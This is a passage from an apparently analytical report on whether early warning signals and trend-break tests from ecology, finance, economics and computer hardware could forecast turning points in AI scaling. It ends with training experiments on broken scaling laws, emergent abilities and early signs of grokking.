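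Results from medicine also count against a general-purpose signal. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analyzed long brain recordings from 28 people, far denser data than ecologists can collect. They found no critical slowing down before any of 105 seizures.

### Financial crashes

Stock markets have long daily records and several well-known crashes. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other American and European indices before the more recent crashes. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none before every crash. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes in the Dow.

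By the formula above, a rise in variance without a rise in autocorrelation suggests that the shocks grew stronger while the restoring force stayed the same. Guttal and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model with two stable states by gradually increasing the noise until it pushed the system from one state to the other. They conclude that the crashes were not critical transitions.

Rising variance might still serve as a warning, so they counted every strong rise (a tau above 0.9) in 115 years of Dow data. Of the 16 they found, nine preceded a major or minor crisis and seven were false alarms. This count depends on a generous window, in which a signal in 1926 counts as predicting the crash of 1929 and one that began in December 1995 counts as predicting the crash of March 2000. If a crash had to follow within a year of the signal's start, seven of the 16 would be hits and nine would be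 false alarms.

Other market studies reached different results. Wen and colleagues list two studies of the American housing market in which autocorrelation and variance both rose. They also studied two currency pairs and found reliable signals before large movements, but only when the interval between observations was shorter than the time the movement took. Their prices were 15 seconds apart, and the signals disappeared as they removed observations.

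### Why known collapses are a biased sample

Many successful tests started from a historical collapse and looked backwards for warning signs. One such study found rising autocorrelation before major climate shifts in the distant past, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes credit it with prompting much of the later research. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that choosing cases this way can by itself create signals.

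They take the name from *People v. Collins*, a 1968 criminal case. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The California Supreme Court reversed the decision because a match does not prove guilt when, among enough people, several innocent ones may fit the description. Likewise, a stable population is very unlikely to collapse by chance in a given year, but a historical record covers many populations and years, so the collapses that researchers pick out may include some that happened by chance.

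To measure the effect, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that shrink to nothing if they fall below a critical size. With $n$ animals, births and deaths occurred at the rates

$$b(n) = \frac{Kn^2}{n^2+h^2}, \qquad d(n) = en + a$$

where $K$, $h$, $e$ and $a$ are constants. Because these never changed, no population was losing stability and none should have produced a warning. Random fluctuations nevertheless drove 266 of 1,000 populations to collapse. When Boettiger and Hastings analysed the stretch of data before each collapse, autocorrelation and variance tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

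A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a run of losses. During that run, each value is close to the one before it and far from the average, so both indicators rise. The apparent warning is the start of the collapse itself, and it would have had little value as a forecast because most populations at that point are still likely to recover.

This choice of cases leaves out the quiet periods, as the first section described, and also makes a sign seem to appear before breaks more often than it does. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid this bias. In their simulations, fitting an explicit model of an approaching bifurcation also avoided it, with no false detections in 266 cases.

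Selective publication probably adds to the bias. Most of the 2014 to 2017 studies that Wen and colleagues list reported warning signals, and Jäger and Füllsack point out that studies that find none rarely get published.

### Three causes of abrupt change

*Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023) classifies abrupt changes by comparing three time scales: how fast the system recovers ($\tau_x$), how fast outside conditions change ($\tau_p$) and how fast random shocks vary ($\tau_\xi$).

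| Cause | Time scales | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of stability | $\tau_p \gg \tau_x \gg \tau_\xi$ | A population collapses as its food slowly runs out |
| Noise | $\tau_p \gg \tau_x \simeq \tau_\xi$ | A run of bad luck destroys a stable population |
| Change too fast to track | $\tau_p \simeq \tau_x \gg \tau_\xi$ | Conditions shift before the system can adjust |

Only a gradual loss of stability reliably produces critical slowing down, because it is the only case in which the system stays near its stable state for a long time while the restoring force weakens. Noise can push a system out of a stable state even when the restoring force has not weakened. When conditions change too fast, the stable state may still exist, but the system falls too far behind it to return.

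Even gradual loss of stability can go unnoticed. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models in which the usual indicators failed to warn of collapse. A system with several variables slows down only in one combination of them, so an observer who measures something else may miss it. Warning signs can also appear without a collapse, because critical slowing down can precede smooth changes as well as abrupt ones. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, therefore treat regime shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as overlapping categories, and place the well-known successes where all three coincide.

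### Electric cars as a test in technology

The closest published analogue to an AI trend is the adoption of new technology. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) tracked the daily share of views that went to electric vehicle advertisements on a British car-selling website from 2018 to 2023. Outside events made this share jump, and then it fell back towards normal. Over the years the jumps took longer to fade, and autocorrelation and variance increased. Boulton and colleagues interpret this as movement towards a tipping point, after which electric cars would dominate the market.

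The slower fading is the most valuable part of this evidence because it measures recovery from identifiable disturbances, so the return time doesn't have to be inferred from background noise. But the fading could also slow for other reasons, such as news coverage that lasts longer as more people consider buying an electric car.

A later study, with Tim Lenton again among the lead authors, found warning patterns in the market share of conventional cars in Europe and China just before the pandemic, according to New Mobility News' *The point of no return* (2026). CIR Magazine's *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs* dates the steady fall in combustion-engine sales to around 2019, so the warning time was short. Europe and China are also among the places where electric cars took off fastest, which leaves the result open to the selection argument. A stronger test would include markets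 where adoption stalled and count how many showed the same pattern.

Car markets plausibly fit the theory. The stable state was the decades in which conventional cars held nearly the whole market. Habit, fuel stations and repair shops were the restoring force, and the gradual fall in battery costs was the slow driver that weakened it. Websites and registries also recorded the outcome frequently.

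### How well AI trends meet the conditions

None of the studies discussed here tested these indicators on AI scaling data, but they do identify conditions that AI trends would have to meet for the indicators to apply.

**A stable state.** Training compute and capability keep growing, so neither has a stable level. People most often imagine a slowdown in which growth levels off at a ceiling, but the theory predicts no critical slowing down in that case. On the logistic curve of the previous section, the ceiling $K$ is the stable state, and differentiating $rN(1-N/K)$ there gives $\lambda = -r$. The restoring force is therefore constant as the growing quantity approaches $K$, whereas critical slowing down occurs when a system is leaving a stable state whose restoring force is fading.

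A better candidate is the distance between each model and the trend line on a logarithmic scale. If something holds growth to a steady rate, these deviations should fade, and they might fade more slowly when the rate is about to change.

Competition could provide a restoring force, since a developer that falls behind has reason to spend more or copy its rivals' methods. The rebound in AI chips' performance per dollar, described in the first section, may be an example. But if lost progress is not made up, each setback shifts all later values. Then $\varphi$ equals 1 even when nothing is wrong, so it cannot rise to give a warning.

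A series that tracks the best AI result so far stays flat until a new model beats that result, so its autocorrelation depends partly on how often developers release models. A change in release schedules could therefore look like a change in resilience.

Early warning signals of lost stability depend on a slow driver, a pressure that builds slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover from a setback. Some possible limits on AI, such as the remaining supply of text or electricity, tighten gradually, but they may not be slow enough. Large data centres take about two years to build, so recovery could take that long. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows 25-fold in two years, and any quantity growing that fast would go from 4% of a fixed ceiling to the ceiling itself in one recovery period. This looks more like a change too fast for the system to keep up with than a gradual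 loss of stability. A sudden loss of funding or a new training method need not involve a slow driver at all.

**Enough observations.** For a series of $n$ values, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/n}$. Suppose ten frontier models appear each year, as in the previous section's example, and an analyst compares two separate two-year windows of 20 models each. Even a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9 would be only 1.8 standard errors, and short samples also tend to underestimate high autocorrelation. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 at two standard errors would require about 560 models in each window, or 56 years of releases. The section on statistical tests discusses how many frontier models the actual data contain.

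Some data are recorded more often, but they don't measure AI scaling trends. Share prices of AI companies change every second, though evidence from stock markets gives little reason to expect critical slowing down in them. A single training run yields thousands of measurements, and the section on controlled experiments covers possible precursors in training runs.

AI best meets the conditions for these warning signals when one technique replaces another, as electric cars replace conventional ones. An analyst could track the daily share of users or computing work that goes to an established type of model. The cost of switching would act as the restoring force, and the falling price of the alternative as the slow driver. However, a warning in this data would point to the replacement of a technique, not necessarily to a change in the overall trend, which can continue through a series of replacements.

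## How turning points were predicted or missed in economies and computer hardware

The warning signals from lakes and stock markets depend on how a system fluctuates around a stable state. Economies grow, so economists usually test instead whether the relationship that described a series in the past still describes it. Decades of published forecasts also show how often forecasters predicted downturns. Computer hardware resembles AI more closely. Engineers kept a steep trend going for about thirty years, and some of them described what would end it long before it ended.

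### Tests for a break in a trend

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the periods before and after that date. If the sums of squared errors from these fits are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n-2k)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients in each line (two for a straight line). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With $k = 2$ and a long series that contains no break, $F$ exceeds 3.0 only 5% of the time.

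The Chow test needs a date that comes from outside the series, such as a change in the law. It also needs more than $k$ observations on each side and independent errors of similar size in both periods. An analyst who tests a date because the chart bends there has used the data to choose it, so the 5% false-positive rate no longer holds.

When the date of a possible break is unknown, the analyst can calculate $F$ for every candidate date and keep the largest value. This is the sup-F test. It needs a stricter threshold because the largest of many values tends to be high even in a stable series. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching over dates raises the false alarm rate by less than this. Donald Andrews calculated the correct thresholds in 1993. For two coefficients and a search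 over the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is about 5.9. An analyst who kept the single-date threshold of 3.0 would find a break in roughly 40% of long series that have none.

Andrews's thresholds apply only when the explanatory variables do not trend over time, so anyone testing a trend line has to simulate new thresholds or test growth rates instead. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, add that the standard thresholds work poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the size of the errors changes over time. They instead generate thresholds from artificial series that reuse the data's own errors, and report that this works well across many kinds of simulated data.

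The search for a break has to leave out both ends of the series, because three or four points are too few to fit a reliable line. If it omits 15% at each end of a ten-year record, it cannot find a break in the most recent 18 months.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, and it adds another break only if the fit improves by more than chance would explain. The analyst must set a minimum length for each segment, so the series has to be long enough to contain several segments of that length.

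These three tests look back over a finished record. CUSUM monitoring (from "cumulative sum") runs as new data arrive. Let $z_t$ be the latest forecast error in standard deviations, negative if the outcome fell short. A running total of the shortfalls is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} - z_t - \kappa)$$

where the allowance $\kappa$ stops ordinary noise from building up. An alarm sounds when $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$, and a second total with the sign reversed watches for accelerations. With the common settings $\kappa = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the method detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten observations and raises a false alarm about once in 465. Lowering $h$ to 4 saves two observations and brings a false alarm about once in 168. These figures assume independent errors and an exactly known baseline. At ten frontier models a year, ten observations would mean a delay of a year.

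### Why forecasts keep failing after a break

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, has long argued that most large forecast failures come from one kind of break, a sudden shift in the level around which a variable moves. Castle, Clements and Hendry note that other suspected causes, such as a badly specified model, do relatively little harm to forecasts if no break occurs.

The previous section's autoregressive model shows why level shifts are so damaging, once the variable $y$ has an average $\mu$ to return to:

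$$y_{t+1} = \mu + \varphi(y_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If the average moves to $\mu^*$ and the forecaster keeps using $\mu$, later forecasts are wrong by $(1-\varphi)(\mu^*-\mu)$ on average. If average annual growth drops from 3% to 1%, for example, and $\varphi = 0.5$, the forecasts are on average one percentage point too high for as long as the forecaster keeps the model, because the model always predicts a partial return to 3%. When $y$ is a growth rate, as here, such a shift is a regime change in the underlying trend.

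Hendry's remedy is to make forecasts adapt quickly. The simplest version predicts that next year's value will equal this year's. In the example, its average error is one point in the first year after the shift, half a point in the second and a quarter in the third. In quiet times, though, the variance of its errors is $2\sigma^2/(1+\varphi)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. With $\varphi = 0.5$, that is a third more than the correct model's.

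An adaptive forecast still misses the break itself. Castle and colleagues also discuss using partial information during a break, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* (2022) likewise says that breaks will occur and that what matters is how forecasters adjust afterward.

Detailed knowledge of how an economy works was not enough to predict turning points either. Most central banks use structural models, which represent the economy as a system of linked equations. According to Hendry and Mizon (2012), almost none of these models forecast the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed.

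### How often forecasters foresee recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, measured forecasters' failure to predict recessions in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. They then checked the average private-sector forecast at four earlier dates.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Share of alarms that were right |
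|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

Forecasters were cautious about predicting recessions and raised few false alarms. An alarm in April of the year before raised the probability of a recession from 12% to 38%, but they raised only 13 alarms in 23 years. In 35 cases, they still expected growth in October of the recession year.

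The forecasts did contain a faint early sign. Between April and October of the year before, forecasters lowered their growth estimates in 134 of the 153 cases. However, average forecasts tend to drift downwards in ordinary years too, so a downward revision alone is weak evidence of a turning point. The revisions were also far too small. The average forecast was 5.9 percentage points above the eventual outcome in April and still 4.8 points above it in October.

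Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical, identifying six of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. A VoxEU column reports very similar results for the OECD. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden, who concluded that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

An and colleagues consider two explanations for missed recessions, that forecasters lack information or that they lack incentives to predict one, since a false alarm may hurt their reputations more than a correct warning helps. They find the first somewhat better supported because forecasters missed booms in much the same way, even though predicting a boom poses little risk to their reputations. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. This similarity is relevant to AI because an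 unexpected acceleration can upset plans as much as a slowdown.

### The yield curve

An inverted yield curve is one of the best-known leading indicators of recession. The yield curve compares interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Lenders usually demand higher rates for tying up their money longer, so ten-year rates normally exceed three-month rates. But the ten-year rate also reflects the short-term rates that investors expect over the decade. If they expect the central bank to cut rates sharply, as it does in recessions, the ten-year rate can fall below the three-month rate, which is called an inversion.

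In the United States, the yield curve inverted before all eight recessions that began between 1969 and 2020, typically six months to two years ahead. That is a much better record than the forecasters', and the warnings came early enough to be useful. The curve also inverted in 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed. The 2019 inversion counts as a correct prediction because a recession began in February 2020, although bond investors could not have foreseen the pandemic that caused it.

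The yield curve inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, one of the longest inversions on record. No recession had begun by the time it returned to its normal slope in late 2024. One plausible explanation is that investors expected falling inflation to bring rate cuts, and inflation fell without a recession. Central banks had also bought large quantities of long-term bonds, which lowers long-term rates regardless of the outlook for growth. So the relationship between an indicator and the economy can change, and eight recessions are too few to show when it has.

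### What simple extrapolation achieves

Some of the best evidence on technological trends comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which uses cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For many past dates, Farmer and Lafond estimated the rate of change from the six years of data up to that date and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

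Their model treats the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ a random shock with a permanent effect. This version forecast better than a fixed trend line with temporary deviations. It is also the case in which critical slowing down gives no warning, as the previous section explained.

If the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, measured in units of the technology's yearly variance, is

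$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term $\tau$ comes from shocks that accumulate, and the term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated rate. Actual errors grew with the horizon as this formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as it implies. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Under the fitted model, a break in the trend can also take years to become visible. Transistor costs fell by an average of 0.50 natural-log units a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. With 16 years of data, the corrected model gives a standard error of about 0.80 log units for a forecast five years ahead. Costs should fall about twelvefold over those five years, and the outcome should be within a factor of 2.2 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. If the rate of decline halved on the day of the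 forecast, costs five years later would be 1.25 log units above the forecast, which is only 1.6 standard errors. The gap would take about twelve years to reach two standard errors.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their technologies went through structural breaks, but conclude that these were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. They also tested only technologies that had improved significantly over their whole record, which excluded 13 of the original 66, including nuclear power. This rule could also exclude a technology that had improved quickly and then stalled for good, so breaks may be more common than in their sample.

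Wright's law, the main alternative to extrapolation over time, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) summarises an earlier test in which Wright's law did slightly better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement gives little assurance that a trend will not break.

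S-curves have a weaker record of predicting turning points. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to improve in irregular steps, with long flat periods and sudden jumps. A forecaster fitting a single S-curve would have mistaken many of those flat periods for the technology's limit.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

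Growth in the speed of individual computer processors slowed sharply in the mid-2000s. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), their speed on standard tests had grown by more than 50% a year until about 2004, enough for a hundredfold gain in ten years.

The earlier growth owed much to a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by a factor $\kappa$ and lower its voltage by the same factor, $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch $\kappa$ times as often. The energy of one switch is proportional to $CV^2$, where $V$ is the voltage and $C$ the capacitance (a measure of the charge the circuit has to move), and both fall by $\kappa$. The heat from each square millimetre therefore changes by

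$$\kappa^2 \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa^2} = 1$$

Each generation had a $\kappa$ of about 1.4, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and produce the same heat. If the voltage stays fixed, the factor $1/\kappa^2$ disappears and the heat roughly doubles with every generation.

The voltage could not keep falling because of leakage. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a threshold voltage $V_{th}$. Below the threshold a small current still gets through:

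$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto e^{-V_{th}/(c\,v_T)}$$

Here $c$ is a constant slightly above 1, and $v_T$ is the thermal voltage, about 0.026 volts at room temperature. The thermal voltage depends on temperature, not transistor size, so it doesn't shrink when transistors do. By the figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), lowering the threshold by 0.16 volts multiplies leakage about a hundredfold. Once leakage used a noticeable part of the power budget, engineers had to stop lowering the threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without the threshold then made the transistors slower.

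Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, the part that controls the flow. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leakage became significant when the layer was less than seven atoms thick.

Designers had made the heat problem worse by roughly doubling clock speeds each generation, when faster transistors accounted for only a 1.4-fold increase. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per unit of chip area rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s. Chips reached the limit of what fans and heat sinks can cool, which the National Research Council estimates at about 130 watts per processor.

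The performance trend stayed close to a straight line almost until it broke. Supply voltage gave an earlier sign. It had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, but began to fall more slowly with the generation the industry reached around 2001, and one generation earlier in the fastest processors. An observer who followed voltage and knew why it mattered could have had about three years' warning.

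### What engineers knew and what they projected

Engineers had known about the problem for much longer. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces this knowledge to Dennard's 1974 paper, which states that leakage below the threshold does not scale as desired. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines in which they expected leakage to remain manageable until 2004, and they were almost exactly right.

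The industry's official projections, by contrast, had clock speeds rising from 1.7 GHz to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. They appeared in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, a consensus of experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The highest speed the National Research Council notes up to 2007 was 4.7 GHz, for a chip it suspected was an exception. The roadmap also projected that the supply voltage of fast chips would fall from 1.1 volts to 0.7 by 2007 and 0.4 by 2016, whereas the Shape of Code puts the practical limit near 1 volt.

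The contributors had considered the physics. They coloured a target red where nobody knew a manufacturable way to reach it, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain. They were listing what the industry would have to achieve to keep its trends going, but readers could easily mistake that for a forecast. About three years after the slowdown began, the 2007 edition cut projected clock-speed growth to about 8% a year and added the limit on heat to its reasons.

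The 2001 edition aimed for 0.4 volts by 2016, while the previous full edition, from 1999, had aimed for 0.3 volts by 2014. This small revision deserved more attention. Repeatedly relaxing a target may be a better early sign of a break in the trend than the target itself, though nobody appears to have counted how often such revisions came before a break.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 30%, each operation takes about half the energy. This helps only with work that programmers can divide into parallel parts. Single-core performance had therefore entered a new regime, while the number of transistors per chip and the total work a chip could do on suitable problems kept growing quickly. A forecaster who correctly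 predicted the end of Dennard scaling could still have been wrong about the measure that mattered to a particular user.

### Moore's law and the Top500 list

People have predicted the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for decades. In 1999, contributors to the chip industry's technology roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems without known solutions that could block further scaling by 2005. In 2001 they brought the date forward to 2003. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* quotes a participant who said that the industry had solved a few of the problems, but most remained and some had been pushed back another year or more.

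Transistors kept shrinking through 2003 and 2005. One of the most serious problems was the thin insulating layer, and in 2007 manufacturers replaced its material with hafnium compounds, which allow a thicker layer to do the same job. Although the 2001 roadmap was too optimistic about clock speed, it underestimated how fast transistor counts would grow. It expected the number of transistors per processor to double only every three years from then on, but the number kept doubling roughly every two years for about another decade.

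The Top500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, shows the reverse pattern, a real slowdown that few people had predicted from the list. The speed of the machine in last place grew by about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, and by about 55% a year over the next six years. The list's organisers had projected from the earlier trend that a machine capable of $10^{18}$ operations a second would appear in about 2019. The first one appeared on the list in 2022.

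This slowdown began about four years after single processors stalled. Builders could compensate for a while by connecting more processors, but each addition required more money and electricity. A stall in a component can therefore warn of a slowdown in the system that contains it. The warning is ambiguous because nobody knows beforehand how long the compensation will last.

### Whether the curve or its cause gave the warning

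The shape of the curve gave no useful warning in any of these cases. Processor performance grew at its usual rate until about 2004, and economic growth forecasts a year before a recession looked much like forecasts for any other year. Early signs did appear in two other series that had a causal link to the trend, supply voltage for processors and bond yields for the economy.

Knowing what could cause a turning point helped predict it more in hardware than in economics. A processor's speed depended on a few measurable quantities, and one of them was approaching a physical limit. A recession can start in many ways, and economists who understood each of them still could not tell which would happen the following year.

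In hardware, known physical limits led to one correct warning, about lowering voltages, and one false alarm, about thinning insulating layers. Engineers in 2001 had no proven solution to either problem, but they could name a possible replacement only for the insulating material. The 2001 roadmap suggested one and estimated that low-power chips might need it by about 2005. Nobody could propose a material that would change the thermal voltage, and a standard textbook said of power consumption, in both its 1995 and 2003 editions, that no new technology seemed to be "around the corner". This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, and two cases cannot establish a rule, but they do suggest asking whether engineers are already working on a specific way around any predicted limit.

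## Controlled experiments on breaks in scaling curves

Historical records contain too few breaks, and too few comparable periods without one, to show how often a warning sign is followed by a break. Training experiments avoid this problem because researchers can train the same small network dozens of times, produce a break, and train other networks in which the break cannot happen. These breaks are changes in how performance responds to more compute, data or training steps, so they don't directly describe changes over calendar time.

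### A formula for curves with breaks

An ordinary scaling law is a power law plus a constant, so the part of the error that can still shrink forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that lets the slope change:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \big[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{-c_i f_i}$$

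Here $y$ is a measure of performance such as test error, $x$ is the quantity that grows, and $n$ is the number of breaks, each of which adds one factor $B_i$. The constant $a$ is the value $y$ approaches as $x$ increases without limit, and $b$ sets the height of the curve. The slope starts at $-c_0$ and changes by $-c_i$ at break $i$, which lies at $x = d_i$. The constant $f_i$ sets how gradual the break is, and small values make it sharp.

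Taking the logarithm of $y-a$ and differentiating gives the slope at any point:

$$-c_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+(d_i/x)^{1/f_i}}$$

The quantity $s_i$ is the share of the change in slope that has already happened. For a gradual break with $f = 1$, this share is 9% when $x$ is a tenth of the way to the break and 33% when it is halfway. For a sharp break with $f = 0.1$, the share is one ten-billionth when $x$ is a tenth of the way and only 0.1% when it is halfway. Data from well before a sharp break therefore contain almost no trace of it.

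On a set of standard tests, the formula extrapolated better than four older ones for 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of these fits, however, the data already included the region around a break. The results show that analysts can often project a curve after it has bent, which is useful for detecting a break but isn't the same as predicting one.

Caballero and colleagues examined this limit with four-digit addition. They trained small networks on between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve steepened sharply at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only with data from 720 examples or more, about 1.7 times as many as at the break. They then simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs. This removed the delay in detecting the break, but they still needed points from 415 upwards,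 so they could not predict the break in advance.

Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods return a single best curve, which doesn't show this uncertainty. A Bayesian method can give a range of curves, but the probability it assigns to an unseen sharp break has to come mostly from assumptions about how common such breaks are.

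### Smooth totals made of sudden changes

A language model's loss, or overall prediction error, is an average over all the tokens in a test text. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 2 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). The overall loss then falls by only 0.002 nats, so even a sudden and complete change in the ability would be almost invisible in it.

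Many such changes can even add up to a smooth scaling law. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe a 2023 model by Michaud and colleagues in which networks learn discrete units of ability. Suppose that networks learn the most common units first, that the $k$th unit matters for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each unit reduces the loss on its tokens by the same amount. After $n$ units, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

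$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in $n$, even though each unit arrives in a single step. A particular ability could therefore improve suddenly while the loss curve stays steady.

Induction heads, a well-studied example, are parts of a network that help it continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B ... A" it predicts "B". Barez and colleagues recount a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of earlier text improved abruptly in the same period, but total loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues saw the change clearly by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th, which isolates how much the extra text helps.

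### Whether the metric creates the jump

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, meaning tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric creates these jumps. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all are right, a model that gets each token right independently with probability $p$ scores $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in ability.

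If this explanation is right for a given ability, forecasters can use $p$ as a simple early sign while the score is still close to zero. But it doesn't seem to be right for every ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to correct answers on two common tests and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. They add that a pass-or-fail score is often what matters in practice.

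By 2026, the evidence supported a weaker version of the claim. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks. Nobody has a general way to tell which jumps reflect an internal change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the network's internal mechanism whenever a threshold-based score jumps.

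### Progress measures before grokking

In some small experiments, a network gets nearly every training example right early on but does well on new examples only much later, and quite suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for gradual changes inside a network before such a jump. They trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113 (dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder) on 30% of all possible pairs. The network soon fitted these almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

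Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the trained network used. It represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation. Its score for a possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$, the key frequencies. All five terms reach their maximum at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

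This knowledge gave them two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss when they remove only those frequencies, and it rises as the network depends less on memorised answers. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general method alongside its memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers, which is when the jump came. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same order of phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

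These measures have limited value as early signs because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define them, so someone watching the first such run would not have known which frequencies to track. More general measures would avoid this problem, but they have a mixed record. For example, the overall size of a network's weights usually changes only during or after the jump, according to *ILDR* (2026).

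Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal that requires no knowledge of the final method. Training adjusts a network using one small batch of examples at a time. Xu applied two batches, $A$ and $B$, in both orders and measured how far apart the resulting parameters were:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

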